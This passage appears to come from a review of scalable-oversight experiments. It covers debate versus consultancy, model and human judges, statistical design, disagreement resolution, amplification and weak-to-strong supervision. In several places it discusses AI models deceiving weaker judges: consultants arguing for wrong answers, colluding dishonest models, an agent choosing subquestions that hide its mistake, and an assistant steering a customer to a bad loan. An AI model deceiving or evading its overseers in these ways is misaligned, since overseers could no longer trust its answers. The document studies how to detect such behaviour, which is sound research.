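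**Defending an answer the speaker thinks false** is a separate handicap. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded the opinions of four models on 145 subjective questions and then had them argue both for and against those opinions. All four won more often when they argued for their own opinion, in consultancy as well as debate, although another model that compared the arguments in isolation preferred the ones that went against the speaker's opinion. When a debater with the right answer wins, it may therefore be because its opponent was reluctant to defend an answer it thought false, and the advantage might shrink against a model without that reluctance. If experimenters ask each model for its own answer beforehand, they can report results separately for debaters that believed their assigned answer and those that didn't.

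### Who speaks last, and what the judge already believes

In a sequential debate the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and nobody can rebut the final speech. Carro and colleagues found that their judge favoured the second speaker well beyond chance in five of six model pairings. If the experimenter's program always put the right answer second, this bias would make the judge look better at identifying the truth than it is.

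The size and even the direction of the effect of order depend on the format. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns. In *When Order Matters* (2026), which studies groups of three models that talk in turn and then take a majority vote, a strong model had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Simultaneous turns remove the unequal chance to reply, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other. An experimenter can swap the speeches afterwards and ask the judge again. A sequential debate has to be rerun in the other order, because the second speaker has already answered the first. Randomising the position of the right answer is the minimum. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team always put the right answer first when they used a single order.

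A **judge's prior belief** can affect the verdict more than the debate does. For each of their subjective questions, Carro and colleagues collected 24 verdicts on simultaneous debates, varying the debaters and the order. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side. The researchers suspect that the judge largely voted for what it already believed, though some positions may be easier to defend. If the judge's prior beliefs are right, the resulting accuracy is wrongly attributed to the protocol.

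The usual control is to have the judge answer directly, with no help. This measures what the judge already knows, including any answers it memorised in training, so a protocol has to beat this control to have added anything. Direct answering doesn't control for the benefit of seeing a proposed answer, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Controlling for that requires an extra condition in which the judge sees the agent's answer but no arguments. Direct answering may also have an unfair advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers' fine-tuning has made models better at answering questions than at judging debates.

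Experimenters can test human judges both before and after they read the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a difference of 10.1 points. Their accuracy beforehand was 63.2% in the debate group and 61.4% in the consultancy group, so 1.8 of those points were there before anyone read an argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) aimed to balance starting beliefs, with half of the judges holding a true general belief about the topic and half a false one. This lets the experimenters count separately how many people a debate corrects and how many it misleads, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

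### The choice of judge

A protocol can gain or lose its advantage when only the judge changes. Debate led consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 with a smaller judge, but by only 3.3 when Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a larger one, because the larger judge could check a consultant's answer without a critic.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined how much judges vary. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, four releases of MiniMax and two other models on judgements with known labels. One test used 419 pairs of responses designed to fool a careless reader. They swapped the order of the two responses, which should never affect the verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed.

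| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the responses swapped places |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0% |
| MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7 | 11.7% to 14.7% |

More accurate judges changed their verdicts less, but the newest MiniMax release was at the top of its family's range for verdict changes. No judge was best for every purpose, so one chosen for its rank on one benchmark may be mediocre on another. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the largest raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on the deceptive pairs but slightly lowered it on a broader set.

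Polling several unreliable judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to fail on the same questions. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues sampled the same model repeatedly and estimated the correlation between its errors at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 on the deceptive pairs. They modelled this with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of a correct vote varies from question to question. With a correlation of 0.7, the five judges' majority would be right only 70.6% of the time. The beta-binomial model's predictions were within two points of the accuracy of real juries, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their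 errors were independent.

Small software decisions matter too. When Yang and colleagues ran a debate between judges, their program recorded "A" for any first verdict it couldn't parse, and kept the previous verdict when it couldn't parse a later one. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the last, but nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate, because the program didn't log these failures.

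### How many questions it takes

Suppose a judge is right about 75% of the time. The standard error of an accuracy measured on *n* questions is √(0.75 × 0.25 / *n*), or 4.3 points for 100 questions. If two protocols use separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or 6.1 points. To be significant at the conventional 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 12 points. With 1,000 questions per protocol, the required difference falls to 3.8 points.

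These thresholds apply to the observed difference. If the true difference were exactly 12 points, the observed difference would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 17 points with 100 questions.

**Pairing**, or running both protocols on the same questions, makes the comparison much more precise. Only the questions on which exactly one protocol's verdict is right help show which protocol is better. If *d* is the share of such questions, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(*d* / *n*). Independent verdicts at 75% accuracy would disagree on 37.5% of questions, which gives the same 6.1 points as before, but verdicts on the same questions usually agree more often than that. The table assumes 10% disagreement for the paired design.

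| Questions | Unpaired: observed difference needed | Unpaired: true difference detected 80% of the time | Paired: observed difference needed | Paired: true difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0 points | 17.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With 100 questions and only ten disagreements, the approximation understates the difference needed for significance. An exact test requires the disagreements to split nine to one, which is a difference of eight points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend pairing because it adds precision without extra data. Miller also advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a gain of 3.0 points can be better evidence than a gain of 3.5 from the same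 number of questions, if the two conditions being compared disagree less often.

The formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same story are not independent, and neither are verdicts on the same debate. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for this dependence. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

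**Multiple tests** produce false discoveries. If 18 independent comparisons involve no real differences, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>, or 60%. Holm's correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It reduces the divisor by one for each later *p*-value and stops at the first failure. Elasky and colleagues had five main comparisons, with two *p*-values below 0.001 and the others at 0.003, 0.234 and 0.930. The three smallest pass their thresholds of 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, and the fourth fails at 0.025. They didn't correct across all of the paper's comparisons, which number about 30. When Yang and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 18 upgrades from one judge to the next, only two improvements remained significant.

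A correction for multiple tests works only if the experimenter counts every test, including those that never reached the paper, so they should fix the analysis in advance. Someone free to choose between accuracy and macro-F1 after seeing the results, or to drop awkward questions, has run more tests than they report. For their first study, Recchia and colleagues set out eight hypotheses and calculated that 192 participants would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect on the main one. Experimenters should also decide in advance how small a difference they will treat as no difference, because a non-significant result doesn't prove equality. Elasky and colleagues rightly describe their two null results as ruling out only gains larger than about three to five points.

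### A matched design for debate against consultancy

The following design asks whether a critic helps a weak judge more than the same amount of one-sided argument does.

The agent answers a large pool of unrelated questions with known answers, once each. The experimenter draws 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones and uses them in every condition. A judge who always agrees with the agent will then score 50%, as in assigned consultancy, but here the agent only defends answers it chose. If the agent is right 75% of the time, the pool needs about 2,000 questions to supply 500 wrong answers.

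| Condition | What the judge gets besides the question |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nothing; the judge solves the problem itself |
| Answer only | The agent's answer |
| Open consultancy | The answer and three speeches for it, of up to 300 words each |
| Debate | The answer, three speeches by the agent and three by a critic, of up to 150 words each |

The critic is a copy of the agent and may agree with the answer, so neither has to argue insincerely. The agent, critic and judge see the same material and have the same tools. Debate and consultancy get the same total budget for private reasoning, and the experimenter checks that the speeches are similar in length. In debate, the agent and critic take their turns simultaneously. The judge reads each debate twice, with the order of the speakers reversed the second time, and also reads each consultancy twice. The experimenter averages the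 two verdicts into one score per question.

Each condition gets ten prompt drafts, which the experimenter tests on a separate set of 100 questions. The experimenter keeps the best draft for each condition and changes nothing afterwards. Three judges from different model families give verdicts, and the experimenter analyses each judge's verdicts separately instead of taking a majority vote. An unreadable verdict counts as half right in every condition, and the report states how many verdicts were unreadable.

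Before the main run, the experimenter publishes the analysis plan. The main result is the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, paired by question, with Holm's correction for the three judges. If the two conditions give different results on 10% of questions, the design has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over three points, even at the strictest of Holm's three thresholds. A difference counts as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies within five points of zero. The experimenter also runs consultancy a second time with fresh speeches and compares it with the first run. Because the two conditions are identical, a significant difference would point to a fault in the procedure.

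The experimenter reports accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, in case the critic persuades the judge to reject right ones. If debate beats consultancy but does no better than the answer-only condition, the consultant probably misled the judge and the critic only undid that effect.

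## Comparisons with fixed models: when debate helps a weaker judge

Most comparisons of oversight protocols use fixed models, which the experimenters prompt but don't train. The results vary widely. In one experiment debate raised a model judge's accuracy from 48% to 76%, and in another it lowered a model judge's accuracy from 72% to 48%. The experiments differ in what the judge lacked, which could be a text, a tool, a larger model's ability or an expert's knowledge, and this difference explains much of the variation.

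A gain over the judge's unaided accuracy is better evidence for debate than a gain over consultancy, which may exist only because the consultant misled the judge.

### A hidden text

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The experimenters typically choose science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). They keep questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time, but most got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to look at the story. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees only the question and two answers, one right and one wrong.

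In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran the first debate experiments on QuALITY. They showed human judges arguments by human debaters and let them look at the story, but not for long enough to read it all. The debates had one turn in the first study and two in the second. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023. They hid the story from the judge, ran longer debates and used skilled participants, twelve of whom belonged to New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. A consultant could write twice as much, so that the judge could get the same amount of text per round under both protocols. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round.

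Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). They had almost no idea of the answer beforehand, and the debaters quoted only 3.5% of a story on average. The judges also gave probabilities, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus the penalties. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 with debate and −1.24 with consultancy, so judges who questioned a human consultant did worse on average than if they had stopped at 50%, despite being right 74% of the time. The penalties account for part of this, but the judges were also too often confident and wrong.

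With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13%. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is not fully controlled, because the team added consultancy and the GPT-4 conditions months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed in the meantime.

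Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between models helped a weaker judge. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, sampled 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. They also limited every transcript to 900 words, so the judge read no more in debate than in consultancy.

| Debaters and consultants | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
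|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge was right 48% of the time with no help, 75.6% with debate, and 92.5% when it read the whole story. Debate therefore recovered 62% of the gap between having no help and having the text. One would expect this result if the debaters produced the decisive evidence for 62% of the questions and had no effect on the rest.

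Other patterns of help would give the same figure, but both teams' reviews of human judges' mistakes also suggest that evidence matters. In the debates that Khan's team reviewed, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotes. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 52% of the errors in consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a consultancy has nobody else who can supply it.

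The gains also depend on the judge being able to trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without verification, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell.

Khan's team then varied persuasiveness by changing the model and the number of speeches it sampled. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate result has not generalised well. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect on tasks with a hidden text and no clear trend on tasks without one. Choosing the best of four speeches made their debaters more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate.

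### A missing tool

In the calculator experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, debate raised the probability the judge assigned to the right answer by only about four percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether debate helps a judge that lacks a tool, because the wrong answers mostly contained errors that a calculator wouldn't reveal, and three of the five agents had no calculator either.

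A better test would use a tool whose results matter to the answer and which the debaters can show to the judge. Khan and colleagues suggest that simulations or experimental data could replace verified quotes in mathematics and physics. If so, withholding a tool from the judge might resemble hiding a text, since the debaters would have evidence that the judge could understand but not produce.

### A smaller model

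In 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. On the three tasks with a hidden text, the results resembled those on QuALITY. Debate beat both alternatives for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone.

The judge saw everything the debaters saw in five other text tasks, which covered college exams, common misconceptions, logic, school maths and graduate-level science. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models served in turn as judge.

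| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Worse |

The one improvement would not be significant after Holm's correction for four judges. Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The ninth task combined text with images, and debate made no significant difference there either (*p* = 0.11).

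One reason for the contrast is that a debater can quote a passage the judge hasn't seen, but can't supply a skill the judge lacks. Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned his ship, and the story contains a line in which he admits to sabotage. Once a debater quotes the line, the judge understands it as well as the debater does. If the debaters disagree about a step in a physics derivation, the judge might read every word and still not know who is right. More argument may not help, because evaluating it takes the same skill.

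Another reason is that a judge with the full question already gets many answers right, which leaves fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right ones it can spoil. Suppose debate corrects 30% of a judge's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. A judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points and loses 5, finishing at 60%. A judge that starts at 80% gains 6 points and loses 8, finishing at 78%.

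In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues showed that debate can produce large gains without hiding information from the judge. Their proposer-critic debates used programming problems from CodeContests+ and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. They compared debate with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it thought wrong.

| Agent | Judge | Task | Agent solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
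|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The paper reports gains of 7 to 16 points. The low end reflects a simpler judge prompt, which reduced the gain for the first pairing to 7.3. The two grid results are less precise than the code results because each uses at most 120 puzzles. For the Claude pairing, the 95% interval runs from 6 to 26 points.

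The difference in solving ability between two models doesn't predict whether the pairing gains from debate. Among the code pairings, the widest difference was 13.2 points, between Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, and debate had no effect there. Being better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't predict gains either, because this was true of all the agents, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing.

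Elasky's team proposes a condition with two parts:

- The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
- The judge must check what the critic says, and not merely report it.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The team also counted how often judges who reached correct verdicts had worked something out for themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges did this at least 91% of the time in debate. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. When a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, a judge can check by tracing the program on that input. These two judges more often noted that the critic disagreed, without checking the claim.

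Where debate helped, it mainly made judges accept fewer wrong answers. Their rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it initially rejected too many right answers. After seeing the critic's opening position, it accepted right answers 33 points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often. A critic that is free to agree can therefore help by making the judge more willing to accept right answers, though it sometimes makes the judge accept wrong ones too.

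Rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the first pairing, macro-F1 was 0.833 with the full debate and 0.846 with only the answer and the critic's opening position. In all three successful pairings, the two versions led to the same verdict at least 94% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. For a single verdict from a fixed model, the shorter procedure of answer, critique and judgement seems to be enough. Rebuttal rounds might still be useful when debate supplies a training reward.

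The two-part condition is a reasonable hypothesis, but as the researchers acknowledge, five pairings are too few to establish it. Both parts held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either part would be enough alone. The part about the critic is also nearly a matter of arithmetic, because a judge that ends up agreeing with the critic gains whatever lead the critic had. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores with debate came within three points of the critic's own. Measuring the critic's lead requires the ground truth, so a user would have to estimate it on similar problems with known answers.

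Bad answer keys can also make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the judge accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong after debate and only 30% without it. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests. One problem asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but the test required nine entries. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge agreed with them, and the benchmark counted the verdict as a mistake. The team's automated review found problems with 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

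### A human non-expert

In the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. This was close to open consultancy, because the model gave its own answers and nobody opposed it. The study showed that such experiments were practical, but it had no debate condition, and Recchia's reanalysis leaves it unclear whether the participants were good at spotting the model's errors.

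The best recent evidence on human judges comes from an October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which collected 507 judgements across five conditions. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Participants, who were not allowed to look anything up, chose the statement they thought true, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

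One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, constraining an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The debater with the true statement described Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

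| Condition | Judgements | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The improvement with debate was significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction). Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about equally in both directions. It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

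The result is less certain than the figure of 507 suggests, because it is based on only 92 judgements. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its recovery could be chance. It finished with 53 right out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only 1.2 standard errors. The changes from before to after differ by about 2.1 standard errors, which is better evidence for debate but would be significant only without a correction for multiple tests.

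The study also tests whether reading a debate on one question helps people judge related questions. In this condition, 89 people read a debate on one aspect of a topic and then judged another. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as transferring, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction, about 0.14 without), so transfer remains possible but undemonstrated. They also note that the score was almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition, but the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the two conditions could still differ by a lot.

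Combining judges looked more promising. With a majority vote among three people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Model judges reading the same debates gave mixed results:

| Judge, with no belief suggested to it | Right before debate | Right after debate |
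|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of the four changes, only those for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got almost eight points worse with consultancy. In further tests, the researchers gave the judges instructions containing a true or false belief about the general topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These tests are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from the assigned belief and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

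Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to overturn a belief. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, but many of the human participants had not encountered them.

### Letting the two sides agree

Debate forces a weak judge to choose between two stronger models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the models try to settle the question themselves. The two models first answer independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads it and gives a verdict. In the debate version, neither model may change its answer.

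The experiment used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level exam questions, with two pairs of consultants and two small judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
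| Better consultant alone, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of questions, consultants and judge. But one of the two answers was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%, about the same as debate. Always taking the better consultant's answer would have beaten both protocols, although a user might not know in advance which consultant was better.

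The judge, GPT-4o mini, also had little effect on the result. It accepted the consultants' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Disagreement Resolution is therefore mainly a way for two models to correct each other.

It also explains why the method helped most with the weakest judge, since a judge needs skill to evaluate a debate but not to accept an agreed answer. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. This pattern comes from a single pair of consultants, since the researchers left the other pair out of the analysis.

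The method assumes that the consultants are honest, as the paper states. Two dishonest models could agree on a wrong answer, and these judges would almost certainly accept it. Debate at least gives one model a reason to expose the other. Disagreement Resolution may improve the answers users get from models they already trust, but that is an easier problem than overseeing models that might lie.

### One account and its exceptions

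Most of these results fit the view that debate helps when the debaters have something the judge lacks, they put it in the transcript, and the judge can tell that it is sound. A verified quote from a hidden story meets these conditions, and so does an input that makes a program fail, provided the judge traces the program on that input. When GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 judged debates on questions they could already see, the debaters often had little to add except more of the kind of reasoning the judges found hard. The critics for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B knew no better than the judges which answers were right.

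For debate to beat consultancy, the consultant must also be able to deceive the judge. Human consultants could do this and GPT-4 in 2023 mostly couldn't, which is why debate beat consultancy with people but not with GPT-4, even though both could quote from the same kind of story hidden from the judge.

The earliest experiments fit this pattern only partly. Parrish's judges could look at the story, so the debaters had less to offer than if it had been hidden. But the judges didn't have time to read it all, so a debater who pointed to the decisive passage should still have helped. The debates were short, but that probably doesn't explain why they didn't help, since Kenton's team found that one round worked about as well as three. The debaters may have lacked skill or chosen their quotes poorly.

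Carro's human judges are a different kind of exception, because they had no verified quotes and couldn't look anything up, yet debate corrected almost five times as many of them as it misled. Perhaps the true claims matched things they half remembered, such as facts about Concorde. The false side may also have argued badly, since models tend to be less persuasive when they defend what they don't believe. Weak arguments for the false side could account for a gain as small as Carro's, but they can't explain all of debate's successes, because Michael's human debaters were good at lying and their judges still reached 84%.

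The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the hardest to explain. Both began at about 85% on the same questions and read arguments from the same model, but after the debates GPT-5.2 rose by almost six points and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about six. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater. But by their own measure of what the judges knew beforehand, GPT-5.2 was just as close. This explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers define the right size of gap before running the experiment.

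The critic-advantage condition is easier to test, because an experimenter can measure both parts before running a full comparison. The most informative next experiment would vary the two parts separately. It would give gpt-oss-20B a much better critic, with the same answers and judge prompt, to test whether a judge that seldom checks can still benefit from good criticism. It would also give Qwen3.5-35B a critic no better than itself, to test whether careful checking helps when the critic has no advantage.

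## Putting amplification and weak-to-strong supervision on the same scale as debate

Debate and consultancy both end with a verdict, so one score can cover them. Amplification ends with an answer that the overseer assembles from parts, and weak-to-strong supervision ends with a trained model. There is no way to convert a judge accuracy of 76% into a performance gap recovered (PGR), or the reverse.

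The protocols can be compared by using each one to label data. The overseer marks proposed answers to a pool of questions as right or wrong, either alone or with the help of debate or amplification. A fresh copy of the strong model is then trained on those labels and scored on a hidden test. If the overseer, the strong model, the unlabelled questions, the training recipe and the test stay the same, any real difference in the final model's accuracy comes from the protocol. The final model answers the test questions without a judge or an opponent, so its score doesn't measure how well a protocol helps someone decide at the moment of use.

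In a talk published as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, described three OpenAI projects that each used a different measure. All three dealt with yes-or-no questions that, in the cases that matter, have no answer key. The weak-to-strong project measured the accuracy of a trained student. The critique project measured whether a critic's comments helped people tell working code from faulty code, and the gain was within the margin of error. In the third project, one model learned to write correct maths solutions that a small verifier would accept, while another tried to get wrong solutions accepted. That project measured how accurately people could judge the solutions in 45 seconds, and their accuracy rose over training. We can't tell from these results which method was best, and Leike called for a clean experiment to compare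 them.

### Amplification, step by step

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues came close to this design. They trained one model on answers produced by amplification and another on the correct answers, then compared the two. One of their five tasks used permutations, which are rules that send each number in a set to a different number in the same set. Here is a small one:

| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
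|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(*x*) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the question is where 1 ends up after 13 applications of the rule, written σ<sup>13</sup>(1). The overseer *H* can look up a single application and can ask the agent *X* about shorter chains. Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, *H* proceeds as follows:

1. *H* asks *X* for σ<sup>6</sup>(1), and *X* answers 3.
2. *H* asks *X* for σ<sup>6</sup>(3), and *X* answers 8.
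3. *H* looks up σ(8), which is 5, and gives 5 as the answer.

*X* then trains on the pair "σ<sup>13</sup>(1), 5" and many like it until it can answer such questions directly. It could already handle chains of six because it had trained on answers that combined two chains of three, and *H* can work out a chain of three with three lookups. Each stage roughly doubles the length, so five stages are enough to reach 63, the longest chain in the experiment.

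Errors can grow in the same way. Suppose *X* is right on 99% of the shortest chains, its errors are independent, and training neither adds nor removes errors. Each doubling of chain length then squares the accuracy, which falls to 98%, 96%, 92% and 85%. Christiano and colleagues found that *H* and *X* together were slightly less accurate at each stage than *X* alone had been at the stage before. The loss stayed small because *X* became almost perfect on short chains before it learned long ones.

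The other four tasks were evaluating a series of assignments, adding up the values of a function, finding the distance between two points in a network and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to. Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. The researchers trained a second model to imitate how the overseer, *H*, chose subquestions and combined the results, and used it to produce the training data for *X*. *H* therefore had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

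This saving is less impressive than it looks, because *H* was a program the researchers wrote, and the number of queries doesn't account for their insight that a long chain can be halved. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, such as choosing between two designs for a transit system. A person could ask separately about cost, usefulness and risk, but would then have to decide how much each matters, which can't be looked up.

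Evidence from language models is thinner and mixed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions identified what a conversation was about, but the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously got lost. This might happen if, for example, an assistant steers a customer towards a bad loan. Accurate answers to "What did the customer ask?" and "Which loan did the assistant recommend?" could reveal nothing wrong.

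*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training the stronger AI to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge. This could relieve the overseer of the hardest step, but in amplification the agent learns what counts as a good answer from the overseer's choice of subquestions. An agent that chooses the subquestions itself could leave out the one that would expose its mistake, as happened by accident in the decomposition of the deception task.

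### Weak-to-strong results by type of task

Burns and colleagues tried weak-to-strong supervision on three kinds of task. Their models, all from the GPT-4 family, differed by a factor of up to ten million in pretraining compute.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, all yes-or-no questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
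| Chess puzzles, predicting the best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies without the preferences |

PGR rose with the size of the student on the language tasks but fell on chess. None of the improvements worked on every type of task. Using intermediate models, for example, helped on chess but made little difference on language and none on preferences. Any comparison with debate therefore depends on which tasks are tested, since weak labels would look nearly sufficient on language tasks alone and almost useless on preferences alone. Preferences are the more relevant case for RLHF, which trains chatbots on such judgements.

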